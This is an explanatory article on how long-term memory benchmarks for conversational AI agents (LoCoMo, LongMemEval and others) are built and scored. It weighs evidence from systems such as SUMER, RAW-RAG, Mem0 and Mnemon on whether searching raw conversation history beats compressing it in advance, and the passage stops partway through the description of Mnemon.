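# Benchmarks for long-term memory in conversational AI agents: separating search from compression

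## How conversational memory benchmarks work

Long-term memory in a conversational AI agent is the ability to use information from earlier conversations with the same person. A user who mentions a nut allergy in March expects the agent to account for it in September. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of long conversations with questions about their content and reference answers for grading. The two best known are LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Papers on new systems still report scores on both, as *ContextFact* did in November 2026.

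A language model by itself retains nothing between conversations, so it can use a fact about the user only if that fact is in the text it reads before answering. The length of that text is measured in tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word), and every model has a context window, the most tokens it can read at one time. The history, meaning everything the user and the agent have said to each other, has no such limit. LongMemEval's larger version contains 500 sessions, or separate conversations, totaling about 1.5 million tokens, or roughly 3,000 per session. At one session a day, a user would fill a million-token window in about eleven months. Long before that, rereading the whole history for every question costs money and delays the answer.

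### Writing, storing and reading

A memory system is software that selects what to store from a conversation history and what to show the model later. In an invented example, a user named Priya asks her assistant on 2 March to shorten a cover letter, and mentions that she now drives to work instead of taking the 7:40 train, which is always packed. On 14 April she asks for a birthday restaurant that is quieter than the last one, where she left before dessert. On 20 May she asks about bicycle lights because she has sold the car and now cycles to the office.

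The system writes to memory during or after each session. A system that relies on search only copies Priya's messages word for word into a raw record. A system that relies on compression instructs a language model to extract what matters from the session, then stores the resulting summary or distilled facts, such as "Priya drives to work". *Organize then Retrieve* (2026) includes notes of this kind, made from a LoCoMo conversation. A speaker called Caroline says on 8 May 2023 that she went to a support group "yesterday". The note gives the date as 7 May 2023 and adds a pointer to the turn it came from. The language model worked out the date when it wrote the note, so the date doesn't have to be worked out again when the note is read.

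A raw record is simple to store because it only grows. The system adds an index so that it can find messages again, often by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Distilled facts need more upkeep. "Priya drives to work" is false after 20 May, so the system has to replace it. This later merging, correcting and reorganising is called consolidation. It can also produce schemas, which are general patterns drawn from many episodes. For example, "Priya avoids crowds and noise" fits both the train and the restaurant episodes, though she never said it. Consolidation can also damage stored facts. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's memory by hand in August 2024 and found that it generally recorded a fact promptly, but often altered it while compressing later sessions.

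The system starts reading when it receives a question. In naive retrieval, it searches the raw record once, by keywords or similarity of meaning, and passes the best matches to the model. In agentic search, the model writes a query, reads the results and uses them to choose its next query. A compressing system may also search, but it searches its notes instead of the raw record. The read budget is the number of tokens a system using any of these methods may read to answer one question.

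Suppose Priya comes back in June and asks three questions. "How do I get to work?" is easiest to answer from the distilled facts, where "cycles" has replaced "drives"; a search of the raw record returns both messages, and the model has to identify the later one. "Which train did I use to take?" is better answered from the raw record, because a model extracting facts in March probably left out the 7:40. "Would I enjoy the street festival on Saturday?" shares no distinctive words with anything she has said. The schema answers it directly, though a search might also find the answer if the model looks for mentions of crowds.

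Search selects information after the question arrives, whereas compression selects it beforehand. Few systems use only one of these approaches. Of the nine that Wu and colleagues surveyed, only three discarded the original text and kept just the compressed version.

### LoCoMo

LoCoMo, introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana et al., 2024), consists of synthetic conversations between pairs of language-model agents. Each agent had a persona and a timeline of causally linked life events, and each pair talked over as many as 35 sessions. Human annotators then edited the conversations to keep them consistent with the timelines.

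The commonly used version has ten conversations. Zheng, McKee and colleagues (2025) used it to train a search agent called SUMER in *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks*. They report an average of 27 sessions, 588 turns and about 17,390 tokens per conversation, with tokens estimated by multiplying word counts by 1.3. *HyMem* (2026) gives a figure closer to 26,000 tokens. Another figure in circulation, 9,000 tokens, comes from an earlier release of 50 shorter conversations.

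The ten conversations come with 1,986 questions. Of these, 446 are adversarial, meaning the right response is to decline to answer. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) found that 444 of them have an empty reference answer. Most papers therefore drop the category and score the remaining 1,540.

| Type | Questions | Share | Sample question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | 54.6% | What did the charity race raise awareness for? | Mental health |
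| Temporal | 321 | 20.8% | When did Caroline go to the LGBTQ support group? | 7 May 2023 |
| Multi-hop | 282 | 18.3% | What LGBTQ+ events has Caroline participated in? | Pride parade, school speech, support group |
| Open-domain | 96 | 6.2% | Would Melanie be considered a member of the LGBTQ community? | Likely no, she does not refer to herself as part of it |

A single-hop question can be answered from one turn of the conversation. In the sample from *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026), a system only has to find the mention of the race. Temporal questions usually add a small calculation. The *LoCoMo* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a testing toolkit, shows that the benchmark stores the support-group question with a pointer to the third turn of the first session, where Caroline says "yesterday", and a hint to use the date of the conversation. Multi-hop questions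 join facts from several turns, and open-domain questions require an inference beyond what either speaker said.

The question-type labels vary between papers more than the table suggests. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) labels the question about Caroline's events single-hop, although its answer combines three separate occasions. *ATANT v1.1* uses "single-hop" for the same 282 questions that *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) calls multi-hop. Anyone comparing scores by type across papers should check the question counts first.

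### LongMemEval

LongMemEval simulates conversations between a person and an assistant, whereas LoCoMo simulates conversations between two friends. Wu and colleagues started from a list of 164 attributes of a person's life, such as occupation, pets and commuting. A language model wrote background paragraphs about these attributes and proposed questions with answers. The researchers kept about 5% of the roughly 1,000 candidates for each question type, usually after rewriting them by hand. They then split each answer into the statements that support it and put each statement in a separate chat session. Two language models played the user and the assistant, and the one playing the user was instructed to reveal the statement indirectly. For example, a user who has bought a car asks about insurance. Human annotators edited about 70% of these sessions.

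The last step was to mix the evidence with unrelated sessions, half simulated and half from public chat collections. The benchmark comes in two standard lengths. LongMemEval-S gives each question a history of about 115,000 tokens in some 50 sessions, and LongMemEval-M uses 500 sessions per question. Every question has its own history, whereas in LoCoMo about 150 questions share one conversation. Wu and colleagues chose filler that would not conflict with the evidence, which keeps the reference answers valid but makes search easier than in a real person's history, where half-relevant and outdated remarks accumulate around any topic.

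The 500 questions test five abilities: extracting information, reasoning across sessions, keeping up with changed facts, reasoning about time, and abstaining when the history doesn't contain the answer. Three question types test information extraction and one tests each of the other abilities, for seven types in all.

| Type | Questions | Sample question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single session, user's statement | 70 | How long is my commute to work? | 45 minutes each way |
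| Single session, assistant's statement | 56 | Which romantic restaurant in Rome did you recommend? | Roscioli |
| Single session, preference | 30 | Can you suggest accessories that complement my photography setup? | Suggestions that fit the user's Sony camera |
| Multi-session | 133 | How many musical instruments do I currently own? | 4 |
| Knowledge update | 78 | Where did I go on my most recent family trip? | Paris (an earlier message mentions Hawaii) |
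| Temporal reasoning | 133 | How many months have passed since my last museum visit with a friend? | 5 |
| Abstention | 30, included in the counts above | How many fish are there in my 30-gallon tank? | The user never mentioned a 30-gallon tank |

Two of these sample questions place very different demands on a search. The commute question is pointed because its wording leads to the user's original message, which contains the words "daily commute" and the answer. The four messages behind the instrument question mention a Korg piano, a Fender guitar, a Yamaha guitar and a drum set, but none contains the word "instrument", and a system has to find all four to get the count right. The instrument question would be trivial for a system that had compiled a list of the user's possessions in advance.

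### Scoring an answer

Maharana and colleagues scored LoCoMo answers by token F1, a measure of word overlap. Precision is the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference answer. Recall is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the system's answer. F1 combines the two:

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

*SF-AMS* (2026), which describes a memory system that ranks stored items and forgets the less important ones, includes a useful example. The question asks what kind of books Caroline has in her library. The reference answer is "kids' books - classics, stories from different cultures, educational books", which is nine words, counting "books" twice. The system left out the first two words and gave the other seven. All seven are in the reference, so precision is 7/7, or 1. Recall is 7/9, or 0.78, and F1 is 0.875.

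That seems fair, but F1 works less well on the question about Melanie in the first table. The system correctly answered "No, Melanie is not a member of the LGBTQ community". Scoring usually removes articles, which leaves eight words in the answer and twelve in the reference. They share only "no", "not" and "of", so F1 is 0.30. The opposite answer, "Likely yes, she does refer to herself as part of it", would score 0.87.

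Cases like this are why benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that marks an answer as right or wrong against the reference. Wu and colleagues use GPT-4o, with separate instructions for several of the question types. For temporal questions, the judge should accept a count of days that is off by one. For knowledge updates, it should accept an answer that mentions the old fact if it also gives the new one. An answer that gives only part of the required information counts as wrong. Wu and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 30 questions of each type, for two answering models. Agreement averaged 97% for one model and 98% for the other, and fell to 90% at worst.

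The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In Zheng and colleagues' LoCoMo results, the memory system MemMachine reaches an F1 of 41.1, against 21.4 for a model that reads the whole conversation. With an LLM judge, MemMachine scores 33.7 and the model that reads everything scores 46.7. LLM judges can also be unreliable. *We audited LoCoMo* (Penfield Labs, 2026) reports that one judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers, and that 6.4% of the answer key contained errors.

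In LongMemEval, human annotators marked where the evidence for each answer lies, so testers can also measure how much of that evidence appears in the top five or ten search results before any model tries to answer. This distinguishes a failure to find the evidence from a failure to understand it, but it works only for systems that expose what they retrieved.

### The comparisons a benchmark needs

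A score of 65% means little without other scores to compare it with. The lowest useful comparison is a run with no memory, in which the model sees only the question. This shows how well it can do by guessing. In a similar test in *SF-AMS*, a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) with the memory system removed still gets an F1 of between 5 and 14, depending on the question type. On open-domain questions, it scores higher than the same model given the long conversation, 13.7 against 5.7. Removing the conversation doesn't give the model more information, so the difference most likely comes from the length and wording of the answers.

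Testers can also give the model only the correct evidence. Any remaining errors come from reasoning or marking, so no memory system could fix them. A third test, the full-context baseline, gives the model the whole history and no memory system. Wu and colleagues ran both tests on LongMemEval-S. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, answered 87.0% of questions correctly from the evidence sessions alone and 60.6% from the full history. Telling it to take notes on each passage before answering raised these scores to 92.4% and 64.0%. With note-taking, better selection of evidence could therefore have raised GPT-4o's score by about 28 points, but it could not have recovered the remaining 7.6.

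Naive retrieval is the most important comparison for compression because it shows whether elaborate memory writing is worth the extra work. *SF-AMS* reports scores on LongMemEval-S of 60.8% for naive retrieval and 54.8% for full context. Of the five memory systems in the same comparison, two beat naive retrieval, with 65.2% and 68.5%. The other three score below full context, the lowest at 39.5%. Without these two baselines, a reader might mistake a mid-ranked memory system for an improvement over simpler methods.

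Testers can set up a baseline badly. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) follows earlier work in cutting the history into chunks of 4,096 tokens before searching it. A LoCoMo conversation makes only about four to six such chunks, so a system that retrieves two of them has read a third to a half of the conversation, which hardly tests search. Smaller chunks would make the search more precise and might make the baseline stronger, which fits the subtitle of *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, "Naive RAG Is Stronger Than We Thought" (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for this kind of retrieval). Scores also vary between runs. *HyMem* ran one system three times on LoCoMo and got overall scores from 87.9 to 89.6, so a one-point lead could be chance.

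### When one system beats another

Suppose system A searches the raw record, system B distils facts in advance, and A scores ten points higher on LoCoMo. The gap may have causes other than the choice between search and compression. A may have had a larger read budget or a better answering model, or it may have phrased its answers more like the reference answers. If A's read budget covered most of a 17,000-token conversation, the search hardly mattered.

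Even if the two systems were matched on all of this, the choice of questions would still affect the comparison. *PRISM* (2026) classifies 73.4% of the 1,540 LoCoMo questions as relying on a single piece of evidence. In a hand-checked sample of 50 multi-hop questions, only a few needed a link between turns that a search on the question itself would miss, which extrapolates to about 17 of the 282 multi-hop questions, with a margin of error from 6 to 47. When a specific question has one supporting passage, the raw record always contains the answer, while compression may lose it. Compression can do better only when the search misses the passage or the model misreads it, so a test made mostly of single-passage questions gives it little opportunity to outperform search.

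When a system that writes distilled facts beats another system on one of these benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether compression or search explains the result. Many such systems also keep the original text, and the facts may only help the search find that text. Wu and colleagues, for example, added extracted facts to the index but left the stored text unchanged, which improved accuracy by an average of 5.4%. That gain could be credited to compression or to search, and the same ambiguity affects every comparison of this kind.

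## The case for searching the raw conversation

A system that compresses a conversation history has to choose what to keep before it sees the question, and it can't recover what it leaves out. In the earlier example, a model that noted "Priya drives to work" in March had no reason to keep the detail about the 7:40 train, which she asked about in June. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, call every such transformation of a history "a bet placed before the question is known". Text takes up little storage, so a system can instead keep every message and decide what matters once it has the question.

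Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, works on consolidation but accepts the premise. In *The components of agent memory* (2026), it describes "dreaming", a process that helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes, and concedes that Claude must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. The dispute is over how much information is lost even when Claude chooses sensibly, and whether the loss matters for the questions people ask.

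For the other half of the argument, Zheng and colleagues cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that search and learning tend to beat hand-crafted knowledge as tasks grow. In a memory system, the hand-crafted part is the instructions for what to extract and how to file it. Zheng and colleagues think developers have tuned these instructions to particular benchmarks, and that the instructions won't suit other kinds of data. A search agent needs few such instructions, so a better model should improve it without a redesign.

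A better model writes better notes, but the notes already in the store stay as the older model wrote them. A new model can search the raw record from its first day of use. A compressing system could rewrite all its notes with each new model, but only if it had kept the raw record.

### How much detail a summary loses

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, directly measured how many facts are lost in compression. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 invented drug facts, each pairing a numbered compound and target with a value such as 47.3 nM. The model compressed the list from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, a ratio of 36.7 to 1. When asked for 20 of the facts, chosen at random, it answered 8 correctly from the summary. For the other 12 (60%), it said it didn't have the information and did not invent an answer.

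With only 20 questions, the true loss could be from about 36% to 81%. It was probably above 60%, because the 3,000-character summary had to cover 2,000 facts, and even a bare list of 800 values like "47.3" would not fit. The material was also about as hard to compress as text can be, since no value could be worked out from the others.

In a second experiment, which was more like a conversation, Zahn and Chana scattered 20 project decisions, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, through a simulated 88-turn conversation. They then summarised it three times, with more work between rounds. After one round, at 9-fold compression, 91% of the decisions were intact. This fell to 62% after two rounds (17-fold) and 46% after three (31-fold). The model's responses showed no sign of uncertainty, even when they violated decisions that the summaries had lost.

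These results are good evidence against squeezing a long history into one short summary, but they don't favour raw text over distilled facts. Zahn and Chana's own remedy, a database of short structured facts, answered every question about the 2,000 correctly. Naive retrieval over the same kind of facts was also perfect at every size up to 10,000. But on a separate set of documents that were nearly identical except for a number or date, it ranked the right one first only 20% of the time.

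### SUMER

Zheng and colleagues, at the Astera Institute in California, tested search against existing memory systems on LoCoMo in November 2025. Their agent, SUMER, uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It stores every message unchanged, with the speaker, session and time, and indexes the messages by meaning.

To answer a question, the agent can search in two ways. A semantic search returns the messages closest in meaning to a query in ordinary language. A keyword search returns every message that contains all the words the agent specifies. The agent can limit either search to one speaker or session, and each result comes with up to two messages on either side. It reads the results, searches again if necessary, and submits an answer. It has at most 20 turns, with up to five searches in each. After training, it used about ten turns on average.

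The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and an algorithm makes the choices that earned more reward more likely. Zheng and colleagues trained on one LoCoMo conversation, which has 191 questions, and tested on the other nine. The agent attempted each training question eight times. The reward for an attempt was

R = J × F1 if the agent submitted an answer, and R = −1 if it did not,

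where J is 1 if an LLM judge accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and F1 is the word overlap with the reference answer. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

A = (R − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

If four attempts earn 1 and four earn 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The successful attempts get an A of +1 and the others get −1, and the algorithm makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely.

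Multiplying by F1 also trains the agent to be brief. Suppose the reference answer is "mental health". The answer "It raised awareness for mental health" is correct, but only two of its six words match, so its F1 and reward are 0.5. Answering just "mental health" earns a reward of 1.

All the systems in the comparison answered with the same untrained Qwen model, except SUMER after training:

| System | What the model reads before answering | Judge score | F1 |
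|---|---|---|---|
| SUMER after training | Results of its own searches | 66.79 | 48.65 |
| SUMER before training | Results of its own searches | 48.55 | 28.07 |
| Full context | The whole conversation | 46.69 | 21.37 |
| Mem0 | 30 extracted memories per speaker | 37.66 | 32.35 |
| Naive retrieval | One 500-token chunk | 35.84 | 24.97 |
| MemMachine | Up to 30 stored messages | 33.70 | 41.09 |
| A-MEM | 10 linked notes | 32.00 | 27.28 |
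| LangMem | Notes stored and searched by one agent per speaker | 17.99 | 10.35 |

Zheng and colleagues describe the result as a 43% gain over the prior best. They are comparing 66.79 with 46.69, the full-context score of a model with no memory system. The gain over Mem0, the memory system with the highest judge score, is 77%.

### What SUMER's lead consists of

Most of SUMER's lead over full context came from training. It was less than 2 points ahead before training, and training added another 18. No other system in the table was trained on LoCoMo questions, so none could learn what a LoCoMo answer looks like.

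The scores by question type suggest that the agent learned more than how to search. Its judge score on temporal questions rose from 22.22 to 62.72, which accounts for nearly half of the overall improvement. The same model, untrained, scored only 17.45 on these questions when given the whole conversation, so finding the passage can't have been its main difficulty. The agent probably learned to turn words like "yesterday" into dates. A model given the full conversation, or Mem0's facts, might have learned this from the same training.

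Before training, SUMER still beat Mem0 by 11 points. This seems a fairer test of search, but it doesn't separate the effect of the store from that of the search method, because SUMER could search repeatedly while Mem0 retrieved its memories once. When Zheng and colleagues removed the neighbouring messages that come with each result, untrained SUMER scored 38.32, about level with Mem0. Much of its advantage before training therefore seems to have come from seeing each message in context. That context is a real benefit of a raw record, though a system could attach the same neighbouring messages to a distilled fact.

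The other baselines are weaker evidence than they appear to be in the table. Zheng and colleagues count MemMachine among the compression systems, but it stored each message unchanged and retrieved up to 30 of them. Its low judge score is therefore evidence against one way of searching raw messages, not against compression. Naive retrieval received one 500-token chunk, about 3% of an average conversation. The published scores for naive retrieval are also inconsistent. Its judge scores by question type imply an overall score of about 16, not 35.84.

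The experiment did not test an agent that searches a compressed store with the same training and number of turns as SUMER, so the 29-point gap between SUMER and Mem0 could reflect training, repeated search, raw text or any mixture of the three.

Another problem is that the LoCoMo conversations are short. Zheng and colleagues estimate that the longest has about 21,000 tokens, and the Qwen model can read 32,000. SUMER had room for 24,576 tokens of searches and results, so it may have read much of the conversation over ten turns. Compression had little to offer in this setting because systems didn't have to leave anything out.

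Zheng and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They present SUMER as an argument about search and compression, not as a new search method, and limit that argument to tasks that require accurately recovering information from the original conversation. They note that LoCoMo fits in the model's context window and that their choice of models makes their scores hard to compare with earlier ones. They also say LoCoMo doesn't meaningfully test whether an agent can keep an up-to-date picture of the world, use past experience to avoid repeating mistakes, or draw general patterns from many episodes. They call for benchmarks with histories far longer than the context window that "create conditions under which compression is plausibly beneficial" and naive search might do worse.

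### A stronger naive baseline

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, from October 2026, fixes the weakest part of Zheng and colleagues' comparison. It reviews 14 earlier papers and finds that several tested naive retrieval with overly large chunks, too few results or no second ranking step. Its version of naive retrieval, RAW-RAG, cuts the history into overlapping windows of 256 tokens. For each question, it takes the 128 windows closest in meaning, has a second model score each one against the question, and passes the 15 highest-scoring windows to the answering model. RAW-RAG doesn't use an agent, train on the benchmark or have a language model rewrite the history.

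The study tests RAW-RAG on LoCoMo, LongMemEval, MEME and MemoryAgentBench. MEME's questions cover facts that change and depend on one another. MemoryAgentBench draws on 14 sources to test recall, learning from examples, understanding of long texts and handling of conflicting facts.

| Benchmark | Answering model | RAW-RAG | Best memory system | RAW-RAG's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | GPT-4o-mini | 89.07 | 88.12 (MemMachine) | 0.95 |
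| LoCoMo | GPT-4.1-mini | 93.70 | 93.05 (EverMemOS) | 0.65 |
| LongMemEval-S | GPT-4.1-mini | 87.53 | 87.40 (Memora) | 0.13 |
| MEME | GPT-4o-mini | 39.30 | 37.06 (MemMachine) | 2.24 |
| MEME | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.19 | 44.71 (MemMachine) | −1.52 |
| MemoryAgentBench | GPT-4o-mini | 48.32 | 43.84 (Memora) | 4.48 |
| MemoryAgentBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.41 | 47.88 (Memora) | 5.53 |

RAW-RAG comes first in six of the seven settings, but it is effectively tied for first on the two best-known benchmarks. Its lead on LongMemEval-S is less than one question out of 500. MemMachine, the closest rival in three settings, also keeps the original messages. The safest reading is that elaborate processing before storage did not improve accuracy on these tests, and it was much slower. RAW-RAG took 20 minutes to store a conversation of nearly a million tokens, while the next-fastest system took over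 three hours and the slowest took 27 hours.

RAW-RAG might have done well because it gave the answering model more to read, so the study repeats the tests with a limit of 5,000 tokens of evidence. On MemoryAgentBench, RAW-RAG was already under the limit, so its score stayed at 48.32. Five other systems tested under the same limit all scored slightly lower than before, and the best of them, Mem0, scored 44.74. The limit put systems that normally supply much more text at a disadvantage, because it cut off everything after the first 5,000 tokens.

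RAW-RAG was the only system rerun on the other three benchmarks. It scored 89.42 on LoCoMo and 89.20 on LongMemEval-S, slightly higher than before, and 38.21 on MEME, slightly lower. These results show that RAW-RAG doesn't need a large read budget, but not how the other systems would perform with a small one. Under the limit, RAW-RAG's evidence is about a fifth to a quarter of a LoCoMo conversation but less than 4% of a LongMemEval-S history, so LongMemEval-S is the better test of search.

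The study's most direct test of compression keeps RAW-RAG's chunks, search and ranking, and changes what the index holds. With extracted facts, the MemoryAgentBench score fell from 48.32 to 28.70. Adding summaries lowered the score by 5.81 points, and adding a graph of related items lowered it by 5.78. However, the largest fall with extracted facts was in learning from examples, where the model has to copy a pattern from earlier cases that extraction tends to destroy. Recall fell less, from 67.85 to 57.25. A better extraction prompt might have reduced the losses.

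The study also examines where information is lost. On MEME, it used the answer key to pick the most relevant items from each system's entire store, to rule out poor search. All seven systems improved but still scored 8 to 29 points below a model given the original evidence, even with no limit on length. The gap was smallest for RAW-RAG and MemMachine, the two that keep the source text. Since RAW-RAG discards nothing and still fell short, part of the gap must come from how the evidence is presented to the model. The much larger gaps for the other systems are consistent with detail being lost when they wrote to memory.

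Compression makes it less likely that the answering model gets the evidence it needs, but makes that evidence easier to use. On MEME, RAW-RAG, which searches raw text, retrieved enough evidence for 76% of questions, more than any other system. When it did, the answering model was right 74% of the time, compared with 87% for EMem, which stores extracted events.

RAW-RAG did less well when the question didn't resemble the evidence. On PersonaMem-v2, which tests whether a model can infer a user's preferences, it came third of seven systems with 49.62%, behind EverMemOS (53.25%) and MemOS (50.72%), both of which build user profiles. On MEME with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model reading the full context beat RAW-RAG by 20 points. The gap was widest on questions where changing one fact alters another. The full-context model got 48% of these right and RAW-RAG under 4%, probably because searching for a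 fact doesn't retrieve the rule that changed it. Zhang (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, found a similar weakness in a simple retrieval system that also writes notes. It matched the best published systems on LongMemEval-S, but a system that extracts facts did better when the agent had to apply a remembered rule that the request didn't mention.

### Training every system the same way

RAW-RAG avoids the problem of unequal training by not training any system. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) instead trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B for each of the five ways of handling a long history that they compared, using the same tasks and reinforcement learning method. All five copies had a context window of 32,768 tokens.

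SUPO and GrepMem, two of the five, differ in only one respect. Both write a summary whenever the context window is nearly full and continue from the summary, but GrepMem also saves every message to a plain text file, which the agent can search for words and patterns. Any difference in their results comes from access to the raw record.

On ContextBench, the agent reads a stream of database records or service logs between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens long, and sees the questions only afterwards. GrepMem answered 95–97% of them correctly, while SUPO and a method that hides older material each answered at most 21%. On another test, where the agent received three research questions before looking for the answers, GrepMem beat SUPO by only 8.8 points. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the argument that a summary loses much less when its writer already knows the questions.

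This is stronger evidence than SUMER provides, because the training was equal and most of the streams were far longer than the context window. It is less relevant to conversation, because ContextBench questions require exact values and counts from machine records, which suit text search but are lost in summaries. Yang and colleagues didn't test a store of distilled facts, and GrepMem itself uses a summary to keep track of its task and falls back on the raw file for details.

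### Whether search improves with the model

Some evidence supports the prediction that search benefits from better models. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* gave three models the original evidence for each MEME question in chronological order, without any search. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.50, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 70.25 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 85.48. On questions in which one change leads to another, they scored 2, 40 and 82, respectively. A strong model can often work out the current facts from the raw messages, but a weak one needs them worked out in advance.

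Li and colleagues tested ReFind, an agentic search system, with two models. ReFind runs up to four rounds of keyword search over unmodified chat logs and needs no training. It can narrow a search by date, skip sessions it has already seen and show the messages around each result. With GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 58.2 on six tasks from MemoryAgentBench. The best system with a prebuilt structure, HippoRAG 2, averaged 53.2, and a single keyword search averaged 48.8. On the LongMemEval questions among those tasks, ReFind led HippoRAG 2 by only 0.6 points. With the stronger GPT-5-mini, its lead on LongMemEval-S was 13.2 points.

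The argument predicts this widening, but the two comparisons used different question sets and judges, and Li and colleagues took the HippoRAG 2 scores from other papers. The GPT-5-mini tests were also small, with 50 questions from LongMemEval-S and 15 from the longer LongMemEval-M. A more informative control changed only the number of searches. Limiting ReFind to one search lowered its score from 93.2 to 84.7 on the shorter histories and from 89.3 to 68.9 on the longer ones. Repeated search seems to matter more as histories grow, though each question in the longer set is worth almost 7 points.

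Two companies with products in this area report similar results. Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) describes an agent that could search each LoCoMo conversation, stored in an ordinary file, by meaning or by exact text. Using GPT-4o mini, the agent scored 74.0%, compared with the 68.5% that Mem0, a competitor, had reported for its best version. Letta argues that the agent did well because models are trained extensively on working with files, and because an agent can rewrite a question as a better query and keep searching.

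Letta's agent did little better than the same model given the full conversation, which scored 72.9% in Mem0's paper. RAW-RAG later scored 85.78% with the same model and a single search, in a setup matched to Mem0's, which suggests that LoCoMo hardly requires repeated search. Letta itself cautions that LoCoMo tests retrieval, and recommends judging memory by how well an agent performs tasks that depend on it.

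The other company is Hatchery. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, reports on its behalf that an agent with database queries and search over its own event log matches or beats specialised memory systems on all the major benchmarks, and that the agent's results improve with stronger models. With strong models, consolidation between sessions added nothing over the logs. This is the boldest version of the case for search, and Hatchery has a commercial interest in it. The design Kumar recommends keeps the log unchanged but builds a hierarchy of derived views on top of it, so some compression still happens before the question arrives.

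## The case for distilling conversations in advance

Search works best when one passage contains the answer, but some knowledge about a person is spread across many passages. The instrument count in LongMemEval depends on four messages, and Priya's dislike of crowds depends on two episodes. A compressing system can combine these pieces once, in advance.

Sometimes nothing in a request suggests that a search is necessary. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy in March, then ask for a cake recipe in September without mentioning it again. A careful search agent might check for dietary needs, but it would have to work out which checks to make for each request. It wouldn't need to if it read a short list of standing facts about the user at the start of each session.

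Facts also change, and a raw record keeps the old versions beside the new ones. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test of agents after facts had changed. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31, so outdated information did more harm than having none. Simple replacement did not help, since an agent that overwrote older entries with the newest also scored 0.21.

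There is also an argument from cost. Suppose that preparing a history takes W tokens and lowers the number of tokens needed per question from s to d. The preparation has paid for itself after n questions if

n > W / (s − d)

Distilling a 115,000-token history takes at least 115,000 tokens, because a model has to read all of it. If distilling cuts the reading per question from 5,000 tokens to 1,000, it starts to save tokens overall no earlier than the 29th question. Someone who uses an assistant every day asks that many questions within weeks. LongMemEval has only one question per history, so a system tested on it never reaches that point.

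### How systems distil a conversation

Mem0, an open-source memory system, is a typical example of fact extraction. In its original 2025 design, a language model reads each new exchange along with a summary of the conversation so far and the last few messages, and writes down any facts worth keeping. On 20 May it might write "Priya cycles to work". The system then looks up the stored facts closest in meaning, which here include "Priya drives to work". The model compares these with the new fact and either adds the new fact, updates an old one, deletes an old one, or changes nothing. Here it should update the old fact. When Priya asks a question, the system retrieves the facts closest to it in meaning and passes them to the answering model.

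Each step can introduce errors. The model may overlook a fact. The lookup may fail to return the old fact, leaving both versions in the store. The model may also treat a new fact as a correction when both are true, for example if Priya still drives on rainy days.

A running summary is simpler. After each session, or whenever the context window is nearly full, the model reads the previous summary and the new messages and writes a new summary of about the same length. The answering model can read all of it, so it doesn't need to search. But each new session leaves less space for the earlier ones, and the model works from its last summary instead of the original messages, so it can't restore a detail it dropped two rounds ago. Zahn and Chana measured this repeated loss.

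Consolidation can run in the background while no user is waiting. The process rereads recent sessions alongside the stored notes, merges duplicates, corrects mistakes and looks for patterns. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's research, traces the idea to "sleep-time compute", a proposal from Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, to use the time between interactions to organise information in advance. Unlike a model that extracts facts during a session, a background process can compare sessions from different months and take longer to do so.

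Dreaming is one such process. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), it runs on a schedule and also looks for patterns across several agents, such as preferences shared by a team. Developers can let it change memories automatically or review the changes first.

### Replacing the record or indexing it

A system can keep a distilled fact such as "Priya cycles to work" and discard the conversation, or it can keep both and use the fact as an index entry linked to the message of 20 May. Both approaches process the conversation before the question arrives, but the system can permanently lose details only if it discards the conversation.

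Wang (2026), in *Mnemon*, uses a standard result from information theory to make the difference precise. Let H be the history, M the recent messages including the question, Y what the reply should convey, and φ(H) the distilled version of the history. I(Y; X) measures how much X reveals about Y. Then

I(Y; M, φ(H)) ≤ I(Y; M, H)

Distilling a conversation history can't add information about the answer to a question, because everything in the distilled version came from the history. The distilled version is as informative as the history only if it keeps all the information in the history about the answer to every question someone might ask. Adding an index while keeping the full history loses no information.

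The inequality doesn't imply that raw text gives better answers. It compares the whole record with the whole distilled version, but a model reads only a small selection and may misinterpret it. Distilling can help the model find and use the right information, and an index offers the same help without deleting anything.

Privacy is still a reason to delete the original. As Wang points out, raw records keep everything an extractor would discard, and an index repeats some of it, so a user's deletion request has to cover both the records and the index.

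### Mnemon with and without its index

Mnemon is Wang's own memory system, released in September 2026. It stores each session as dated chunks of up to about 600 characters. A background job then reads the chunks once, in order, and a small language model builds an index with three kinds of entry:

- events, arranged on a timeline for each topic
- dated histories of values that can change, with contradictions marked
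- standing instructions and preferences

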